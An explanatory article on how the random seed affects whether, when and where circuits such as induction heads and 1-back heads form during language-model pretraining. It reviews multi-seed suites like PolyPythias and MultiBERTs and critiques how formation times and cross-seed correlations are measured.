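# How the random seed affects whether and when circuits form in neural network training

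## What a seed changes, and what it means for a circuit to form

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. The weights start at random values, and the network goes through the training data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so training again with only the seed changed produces a different network. The two networks often perform about equally well but may work differently inside. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, because its researchers often study a single trained copy of a model. If another seed would have produced a different mechanism, or the same mechanism much later in training, their findings describe that copy and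 perhaps not the model in general.

### A training run and its seed

A run is one complete training of a model from one seed. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In Pythia, a family of open language models that researchers often use to study training, a run has 143,000 steps. At each step, the training program feeds the model 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. It then computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted those tokens, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The program also saves 154 copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. It saves them at step 0, at each power of two up to step 512, and at every thousandth step after that.

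The seed is the starting number for a pseudorandom number generator, a routine whose output looks random but is identical whenever it starts from the same seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists what training programs usually use the generator for. It sets the starting weights and often decides which training examples go into which batch. In models that use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, it picks the units. Programs that train image classifiers may also use it to crop or flip the pictures.

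For language models, a new seed can change the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software used to train Pythia shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. A new seed therefore cuts the text in different places, and the model trains on sequences that no other run contains. PolyPythias is a multi-seed suite, a released set of models trained alike except for the seed, with ten runs at each of five model sizes.

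Changing "the seed" normally changes every source of randomness at once, though an experimenter can give each source its own seed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 small image classifiers for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.23 percentage points with new starting weights, 0.25 with a new data order and 0.26 with everything varying, so it hardly mattered which source they varied. However, they measured predictions and the overall similarity of representations, and a particular circuit might still depend more on one source than on another.

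### Why the same seed can give a different run

Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same model, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads and can combine the partial sums in a different order each time.

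According to PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), the fast attention routines compute their gradients non-deterministically by default. Developers can force deterministic operations, which are often slower, but even then PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across software releases or hardware platforms. These settings also don't remove the differences between GPU types, a problem that *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports training a small network non-deterministically 1,000 times and finding that even the same user on the same machine could not reproduce the resulting models. Deterministic training took 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for non-deterministic training, which helps explain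 why people don't use it.

Training amplifies rounding errors. Summers and Dinneen trained a classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed, but in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the two accuracies were 30.85% and 41.27%. Both models ended near 90%, but over many such runs the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as a full set of new starting weights. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes a similar test with short trainings, in which nudging one starting weight made pairs of classifiers disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. A comparison across seeds on ordinary hardware therefore also includes some hardware noise. Repeating a run from its published seed may not recover the published model, so the saved checkpoint is the only secure record of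 it.

### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The most common example in research on training is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already appeared once in the text.

The circuit is part of a transformer, the standard design for language models. For every token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. Most components work on one position at a time, but attention heads move information from some positions to others. For each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the ones before it, then copies information from them in those proportions. A head "attends to" the tokens that get most of the weight.

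Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where a good guess for the next word is "sat". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how two heads in different layers can arrive at it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. At the position of "sat" it adds a record that the preceding token was "cat".
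2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second "cat" and compares it with those records. The match is at "sat", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

A head that attends mainly to the previous token, as in step 1, is also called a 1-back head. The induction head can only use a record that an earlier layer has added, so Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

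For larger models, where tracing the weights is much harder, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from knowing which words tend to follow which.

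### Saying when a circuit formed

Olsson and colleagues saved dozens of checkpoints per run and found that induction heads appear quite suddenly, within a window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that before this window, the model predicts from token frequencies and does no better when the same pair of tokens has appeared earlier. Even though the change is sudden, the exact date of formation depends on three choices the researcher makes.

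One choice is the measure. For 1-back heads, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses the average share of attention that head *h* gives to the preceding token in a sentence of *n* tokens:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the token before it. A value of 1 would mean that the head attends to nothing else. Other measures go by performance. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the "learning time" is the number of sequences a model trains on before its loss falls below 0.4 × log 2, or about 0.28, where log 2 is the loss of a coin toss between two answers. Nothing guarantees that an attention pattern and a loss will give the same date, since a head can attend to the right place before later components make any use of what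 it copies.

The remaining choices are a threshold for the measure and the checkpoints at which to take it. Formation time is the training step, or token count, at which the measure crosses the threshold. In practice, this is the first saved checkpoint where the measure is at or above the threshold. If the measure has not crossed the threshold by the end of training, the circuit is counted as having failed to form in that run.

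The table shows an invented example. In run A, an induction score rises in a straight line from 0 at step 800 to 0.8 at step 2,400 and stays there. Run B, which uses a different seed, follows the same curve 300 steps later.

| Threshold | Run | Checkpoint every 100 steps | Every 1,000 steps | Every 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 1,200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | B | 1,500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
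| 0.5 | A | 1,800 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | B | 2,100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | A and B | fails to form | fails to form | fails to form |

The true gap between the runs is always 300 steps. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the measured gap is zero at one threshold and 1,000 steps at another. If the threshold is strict enough, both runs count as failures instead of successes.

Published studies have the same problem. At Pythia's batch size, the window that Olsson and colleagues report would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, and only one of Pythia's saved checkpoints falls inside it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses 8 checkpoints per model and puts the arrival of induction heads at around step 1,000. Eight checkpoints are enough to show that the heads come early in a run of 143,000 steps, but too few to rank seeds by date. *Start Making Sense(s)*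 (2025) uses all 154 checkpoints for nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, while *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) divides training into intervals of 100 steps and can place an emergence window at steps 1,400 to 1,500. To make the date depend less on an arbitrary threshold, Trott dates the onset of 1-back attention at a range of thresholds and averages the results. Averaging cannot recover what happened between checkpoints, though, and Trott used only 16 per run.

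### What can differ between two runs

Two runs may form the same circuit at the same step but in different places, with the induction head in layer 3 of one model and layer 4 of the other. They may also produce the same behaviour with different algorithms. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head, which is possible in models that keep position information in the residual stream: one head finds the earlier "cat" and copies its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. Both versions would predict "sat" and could pass the test on repeated random tokens, so telling them apart requires examining how the heads use one another's outputs.

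A run may not form the circuit during training. Such a run has no formation time, so an average formation time leaves it out without showing that it failed. The circuit might still have formed with more training. When results across many seeds fall into two separate clusters, such as successful and failed runs, the distribution is bimodal, and the mean may not describe any actual run. An outlier is a single run whose result lies far from those of the other seeds of the same model. With only five or ten seeds, it can be hard to tell whether one odd result is an outlier or the first example of a second cluster.

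### Why a head's number means nothing

Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, so "L3H1" is head 1 of layer 3. If the induction head is L3H1 in one run and L3H6 in another, the seed hasn't changed anything that matters. All the heads in a layer work in parallel from the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs. Because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's computation unchanged. A layer of 12 heads has 479,001,600 such orderings, all equivalent. The usual random initialization doesn't favour any slot over the others either. Trott notes that a few unusual architectures do give heads a meaningful arrangement, but the standard transformer does not.

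Comparing runs therefore requires matching heads by what they do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) run the same prompts through two models and record every head's attention weights. They then pair each head in one model with the most similar head in the same layer of the other, whatever its number. When they search all layers instead, the best match for most heads is still in the same layer, though for heads in the middle layers it is often in a neighbouring one.

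Layer numbers matter because a layer can use what earlier layers have added, but not what later layers add. An induction head that forms in layer 4 instead of layer 3 is therefore in a meaningfully different position, though it may still implement the same algorithm.

### Five ways for two circuits to correspond

If we can't use numbering to decide whether two models have "the same" circuit, we need other criteria. Trott proposes five ways in which circuits can correspond. The approach comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections even though no two brains match neuron for neuron.

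- Functional: components in both models do the same job. Heads in each pass the test for prefix matching and copying, for example.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, say after about 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: they sit in similar places, either absolutely (layer 3 in both) or relatively (halfway up in both).
- Relational: they stand in the same relation to other components, as when an induction head in each model draws on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.
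- Configurational: they correspond to a similar geometric structure in the weights or activations. An example would be induction heads whose weights occupy the same region of weight-space in every model.

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for saying that two circuits implement the same function, and probably the only kind strictly necessary. Two circuits can correspond in some of the five ways but not others. In Trott's measurements on Pythia, the timing of 1-back heads was far more consistent across seeds than their position. Two heads can also correspond functionally, by passing the same behavioural test, while running different algorithms. A claim that a circuit "appears in every seed" therefore needs to specify which kind of correspondence is meant.

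## Repeated pretraining runs measured as whole models

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It is expensive, so researchers usually study models that someone else trained once. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such a model, the "artifact", from the "procedure" that produced it. Separating the two requires several runs of the same procedure. A few groups have done such runs and released the models, and the simplest way to use them is to compare whole models by their predictions, test answers and overall weight statistics.

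### The multi-seed suites

Sellam and colleagues trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, with 25 different seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. For 20 of the runs, they released only the finished model. The other five runs come with 28 checkpoints each, but none between step 0 and step 20,000, so the collection is much better for comparing finished models than for studying early training.

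Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues at Stanford CRFM (2021) trained fewer models and saved far more checkpoints. They ran the small and medium versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's next-word prediction model, with five seeds each. Some runs crashed because numbers inside the attention computation grew too large for the 16-bit format that stored them. The overflow came at different points in different runs and was worse in larger models. Switching that computation to 32-bit and scaling its values down in later layers fixed the crashes, but the team warned that many of the finished runs might still have "structural flaws". A difference between two of these models could therefore reflect numerical problems.

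PolyPythias covers more sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). It has ten runs at each size, the original Pythia run and nine new ones. Van der Wal and colleagues also released the shuffled training data for each seed, so a researcher can look up which data a model was trained on before a given checkpoint.

Some later suites are larger, but some or all of their runs are short. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets to predict which data works best. They used three seeds throughout, but for models smaller than 1 billion parameters, the second and third runs stop after 25% of the planned computation. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, released Parc, which has six seeds for each of three architectures, with the same text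 in the same order for all three. Its runs last only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, less than the 2.5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads begin to appear.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses another family, Delphi, in which models of the same size differ only in their seed. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the team that trained them has not released the checkpoints. Of the suites in the table below, PolyPythias has the best combination of seeds, sizes and early checkpoints for studying when circuits form.

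| Suite | Model sizes | Seeds | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | 28 for each of five runs, otherwise final only |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | about 610 per run |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4M to 1B | 3 per size and dataset | over 30,000 in total |
| Parc | 130M, 160M, 169M (one per architecture) | 6 per architecture | 73 per run |

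### Learning curves for individual tokens

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with five seeds and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They tracked each model's surprisal on one million tokens of text that it had not trained on. Surprisal is −log₂ P(w), where P(w) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token *w*, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A token's learning curve plots its surprisal over training. The curve usually falls but may rise for a while when the model gets worse at predicting that token.

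The runs shared many of these rises and falls. After smoothing, a token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Chang and colleagues also measured when the models learned each token. They defined a token's "age of acquisition" as the step, on a logarithmic scale, at which its smoothed curve first gets halfway from chance level to its lowest point. This is like a formation time, but for a prediction instead of a circuit. Ages of acquisition had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs, so the runs learned tokens in much the same order, though they could still learn some tokens at quite different times.

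Similarity between the runs was high throughout, with a correlation above 0.95 after step 1,000. It peaked when the models were predicting mainly from how common each word is, then fell as they began to use the preceding words. It reached a low point when the models most resembled a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, and then rose for the rest of training.

Michaelov and colleagues found the same progression from word frequencies to longer and longer word sequences in Parc, PolyPythias and the Stanford GPT-2 runs. Results varied so little between seeds that the confidence intervals on most of their graphs are almost invisible. In Parc, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even between architectures. Two of those architectures, Mamba and RWKV, lack a transformer's attention heads, so they can't contain the induction circuit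 in the form described earlier. Two models can therefore make very similar predictions, at least in early training, without having the same circuit.

### Four phases of convergence and divergence

Correlation can also miss differences in the predictions themselves. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, give the example of two models that both predict from word frequency, one much more confidently than the other. Their surprisals correlate almost perfectly even though their probabilities differ. Conversely, two untrained models make similar predictions, since both spread probability almost evenly over all tokens, but their correlation is near zero because the small differences are random.

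Fehlauer and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities that two models give to the next token:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s)), summed over every possible next token *s*.

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities from the two models. The divergence is 0 if they match and grows as they differ more. For example, suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 50% and 50% while the other gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the models gives about 0.37, because the measure isn't symmetric. Fehlauer and colleagues average the divergence over pairs of seeds and many contexts, then negate it to measure convergence.

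They applied this to five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models still give almost equal probability to every token, and the distance between seeds barely changes.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, the seeds quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they quickly move apart as they begin to use context.
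4. From about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster, while the smallest hardly do it at all and finish about as far apart as they started.

The models' loss keeps falling during the third phase, so they all get better at predicting text, but in different ways. During the later convergence, predictions from different seeds become similar on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but differ more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the predictions are further apart at the end of training than at the start. In MultiBERTs, which has no checkpoints early enough to show the first two phases, Fehlauer and colleagues still found a divergence followed by a slow reconvergence.

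The start of the fourth phase coincides with a rise in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Fehlauer and colleagues measure this by how much easier the 500th token becomes to predict when the model sees 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. Because induction heads are thought to produce this ability, the researchers suggest that these heads may also stabilize training. Their only evidence is that the timing matches, and Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, also changes around then. It rises during a warm-up period that ends around step 2,000, and the researchers acknowledge that this may affect their results. The nearest checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, are too far apart to show which change came first.

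Disagreement between seeds shrinks slowly as models get larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions lie from the pooled prediction of its group, again using KL divergence. This disagreement falls roughly as N^(−γ), where *N* is the number of parameters. For the publicly released families that differ only by seed (Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi), γ is between about 0.14 and 0.20, so making a model ten times larger would reduce disagreement by about 27% to 37%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained their own models to predict text one character at a time. For these, γ was only about 0.08 in the same comparison, a reduction of about 17%.

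### Agreement on test answers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared PolyPythias models on multiple-choice tests, using Cohen's kappa to measure how often two models choose the same answer beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models answer four-option questions and choose each option equally often. They would agree on 25% of questions by chance. If they agree on 62.5%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.5.

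On two science tests, ARC (Easy) and SciQ, agreement with the seed 0 model peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there. At the peak, the models were only beginning to give non-random answers, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they were all choosing the same wrong ones. This fits the learning curves, which were most alike across seeds while the models relied on word frequency.

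By the end of training, runs of the same model size had similar accuracy in nearly every case but still answered many individual questions differently. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy can also vary between runs of larger models, with standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on some datasets at 1 billion parameters.

Individual models kept changing their answers long after the agreement between seeds had levelled off at a kappa of about 0.5, so that plateau does not show that training had settled. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each model's answers during training with its own final answers. Agreement with the final answers reached a kappa of about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then rose until the end of training, while the seeds did not move closer together on average.

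### Probing the internal representations

Van der Wal and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of a word or text from a model's internal activations. If a simple probe can identify nouns, the activations must contain information about parts of speech. They trained probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech, grammatical structure, names and sentiment. They penalized complicated probes during training, because an unrestricted probe can learn a task by itself even from random activations.

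Probe performance began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000, then stayed stable on most tasks, except in the smallest models. The trajectories varied little between seeds and were very similar between model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 for the main accuracy score.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, but their scores show only that each run contains about the same amount of readable information at about the same time. They also measured the angle between probes to see how far a representation had shifted, but only between successive checkpoints of a single run. Two seeds could therefore get the same scores while storing the information in different directions, layers or heads.

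### Turning weight statistics into training phases

Predictions and probes both depend on which text the researcher chooses. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the weights directly, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for dividing a sequence of measurements into stages. Hu and colleagues had introduced the approach for neural network training in 2023. It works as follows:

1. For every checkpoint, compute 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. Several of these concern singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix of weights stretches its input in different directions.
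2. Within each model size, rescale the statistics across seeds to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that those with large values don't dominate.
3. Assume that at each checkpoint *t* the run is in one of five hidden states, s_t. The state determines which values of the statistics, x_t, are likely at that checkpoint, and also which state is likely to come next.
4. Estimate these probabilities with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess, works out how likely each state is at each checkpoint, updates the guess to match, and repeats.
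5. Label each checkpoint with its state. The sequence of states is the run's "training map".

In symbols, the probability of a particular series of states and statistics is

P(s, x) = P(s₁) × P(x₁ | s₁) × Π P(s_t | s_{t−1}) × P(x_t | s_t), where the product runs from t = 2 to the last checkpoint.

Van der Wal and colleagues chose five states because that number came close to the best trade-off between fit and complexity at every model size. Each state, such as "State 2", is only a range of weight statistics in which runs spend some time. No state is known to correspond to the model learning something in particular.

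Nearly every run passed through the states in order, from 0 to 4. The table gives the average step of each transition and its standard deviation across seeds. The 410M row leaves out the two outlier runs, seeds 3 and 4.

| Size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
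| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The paper's text puts the first transition around step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the figures in its table put the second and third much later at every size.

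For the four smaller sizes, the seed shifts a transition by at most a few thousand steps. At 160M, every run makes the first transition at the same saved checkpoint, but checkpoints there are 1,000 steps apart, so smaller differences could go undetected. The 410M runs vary much more. For the first transition, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and since no step can be negative, at least one run must have changed state far later than most. This spread, which Van der Wal and colleagues don't explain, is a sign of variation at the largest size in addition to the two outliers.

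### The two outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers by comparing each run's final accuracy with that of the other seeds of the same size, on four tests where every model beat chance. Only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, were more than two standard deviations from the mean. These were also the only runs whose training loss spiked, meaning that their predictions suddenly became much worse.

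Their training maps were also unusual. Both runs entered state 2 too early and never made the normal transition to state 3, in which the weights become slightly smaller and less varied. Instead they jumped to state 4 as the variance of their singular values rose, then fell back to an earlier state as that variance collapsed and test performance dropped sharply. Earlier work described a similar pattern in small language models, where the singular values first become more even and then suddenly degenerate.

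The two runs left the normal path long before their test scores got worse, which suggests that weight statistics could give an early warning. To test this, van der Wal and colleagues used linear regression to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. At 410M, the regression explained 99% of the variation between runs. It explained 96% or 97% when they assigned the states using a hidden Markov model trained on the 31M, 70M or 160M runs, but only 18% when the model was trained on the 14M runs.

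The high percentages are less impressive than they look. The five counts have a fixed total, so only four can vary freely, but with four free variables and ten runs, a regression on pure noise would still explain about 44% of the variation on average. One very bad run, seed 4, also accounts for about four-fifths of the actual variation, so a regression that only separated this run from the others would score well. The fitted values, which the paper labels as coefficients, are −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight.

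The early departure is visible in hindsight, but it didn't provide a usable forecast. When van der Wal and colleagues used only the first part of each run, they couldn't predict final accuracy reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that their method counts states and ignores their order, and a run that enters state 2 early initially differs from the others by only a few counts. The normal 410M runs also don't reach their last state until about step 114,000, so counts taken before then are missing a whole phase.

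These runs are clear evidence that a seed can spoil training, but they don't show which part of the seed was responsible. Van der Wal and colleagues released runs that vary only the data or only the starting weights, but only at the 160M size. The outliers also don't show that a circuit failed to form, because a loss spike could damage a circuit that had formed normally thousands of steps earlier, and final accuracy would look the same. The outliers can also affect other studies. Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds, including the outlier seed 3, so four of their ten pairs of 410M models include an outlier.

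### Whether the phases correspond to circuits

None of these measures identifies a circuit. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that step 1,000, when the models start giving non-random answers, is close to the 2.5-billion-token mark where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. They also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that several kinds of attention head emerge in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. But many things change during this period, including the learning rate, so the overlap in timing can't show that a circuit caused the change in behaviour. The later transitions, from step 18,000 onwards, come well after these heads have appeared.

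Van der Wal and colleagues leave the link between training phases and circuit formation open, and suggest using PolyPythias to study it. The timing of early transitions may vary too little between runs to test the link. If a phase change depended on induction heads, runs that formed them later should also change phase later, but at 160M every run makes its first transition at the same checkpoint. The 410M runs vary much more, but there are only eight of them without the outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore suggest intervening in training, for example by delaying a circuit and checking whether the phase change also comes later.

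## Attention heads tracked through repeated pretraining runs

Researchers measure individual attention heads at successive checkpoints to find out when a particular head began performing its function and whether every run formed such a head, which whole-model comparisons can't show. Only a few groups have done this with several seeds of the same language model. They found that the heads appear at roughly the same time in every run, but not always in the same layer. The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks because few checkpoints fall in the period when the heads form.

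### Early evidence from models of different sizes

The idea that circuits form on a common schedule comes partly from comparisons between model sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of five original Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for a small set of connections between components that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance on a task. They tested each set by replacing the signals on all the other connections with signals from a misleading input.

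In "greater-than", one of the four tasks, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Most of the models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, and began to succeed at greater-than almost immediately after that. Name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner.

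This comparison used one run of each model size, so it varied the size but not the seed. Pythia's developers gave all the original models the same data in the same order. The models might therefore have formed their heads together because they reached the same useful text at the same step, and only runs with other seeds can rule that out.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the heads performing a given function can change during a single run while the overall algorithm stays the same. Because a circuit's location can change in this way, comparing seeds only at the end of training is complicated.

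### 1-back heads in nine seeds

Trott tested whether 1-back heads follow the common schedule. The study used nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), or 36 runs in total. At each checkpoint, Trott ran the model on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and scored every head by its average share of attention to the preceding token. A run's trajectory is the highest score in the model at each checkpoint, plotted over training.

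In all 36 runs, the trajectory began to climb at around step 1,000. A single smooth curve fitted to all the runs together explained 95% of the variation in the scores, with the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. In the 14M runs, the trajectory was nearly the same for all ten stories used as text. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher peaks.

The heads' positions were less consistent. The 14M model has six layers, and its strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Positions agreed even less between model sizes, though middle layers tended to have the highest scores and later layers lower ones. The findings about position, unlike those about timing, did not hold when Trott used a different measure, which compared a head's attention to the preceding token with its attention to the current one.

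Trott measured only where the heads attend, so a circuit that uses what they copy could still start working at different times in different runs.

### What a correlation of 0.99 can hide

Trott measured the agreement by calculating the correlation between every pair of trajectories. It averaged 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Correlation is a poor measure of differences in timing, so even values this high could hide them.

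Correlation ignores height. If one run's trajectory were half as high as another's at every checkpoint, their correlation would still be 1. Correlation also depends heavily on the checkpoints before and after scores climb. Of the 16 checkpoints that Trott used, 11 come at or before step 512, when most scores are still low, and three come at step 50,000 or later, when the climb is over. Any two runs will agree at nearly all of these 14. The paper's list prints step 1,000 twice, so it is unclear which checkpoint came next.

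An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a head's score at step *s* follows the S-shaped curve

score(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × log₂(s / m))),

where *m* is the step at which the curve is halfway up. In run A, *m* is 1,000. In run B, it is 1,414, which is half a doubling later (1,000 × √2).

| Step | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
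| Run B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Run B reaches its halfway point 41% later than run A, and at step 1,000 its score is little more than half of run A's. Yet the two curves have a correlation of 0.99 over Trott's 16 checkpoints, whether the unclear checkpoint is step 2,000 or step 10,000. If run B took twice as long as run A, reaching its halfway point at step 2,000, the correlation would still be 0.95 if the unclear checkpoint is step 2,000 and 0.98 if it is step 10,000.

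The real runs may not have differed so much, but two of Trott's other figures suggest that some differed more than the average implies. Correlations between models of the same size trained with different seeds averaged 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Since no correlation can exceed 1, at least one pair must have had a correlation of about 0.9 or lower, even allowing for rounding. The 0.04 could be a misprint, because the standard deviation for models of different sizes was only 0.003.

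The other figure comes from a map on which Trott placed runs with similar trajectories close together. For each model size, Trott divided the average distance to the other sizes by the average distance of the seeds from the centre of their own group. The ratio was 11.4 for the 14M runs, which formed a tight cluster, but only 2.4 for the 160M runs, where the spread between seeds was about 40% of the distance between sizes.

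### Word-sense heads in nine seeds

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott studied attention heads that help a model work out which meaning of a word is intended. For example, "lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each head attends from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. To measure how well the model separates the meanings, they calculated the distance between its internal representations of the noun in each of 504 sentence pairs, then checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

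The researchers began with the main 14M run. By step 2,000, the distances explained nearly as much of the variation in people's ratings as they would at the end of training, about 15%. Two heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the settling word at about the same time. The researchers then disabled these heads by zeroing the weights that direct their attention. The model lost about 21 percentage points more of its performance than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer, so the heads contributed to the task.

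Rivière and Trott measured attention and performance in the nine other seeds, using all 154 checkpoints. Performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints in every seed, and attention to the settling word always changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A related skill, preferring "wooden beam" to "beam wooden", also improved suddenly in all the seeds, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. At the end of training, the head that attended most to the settling word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

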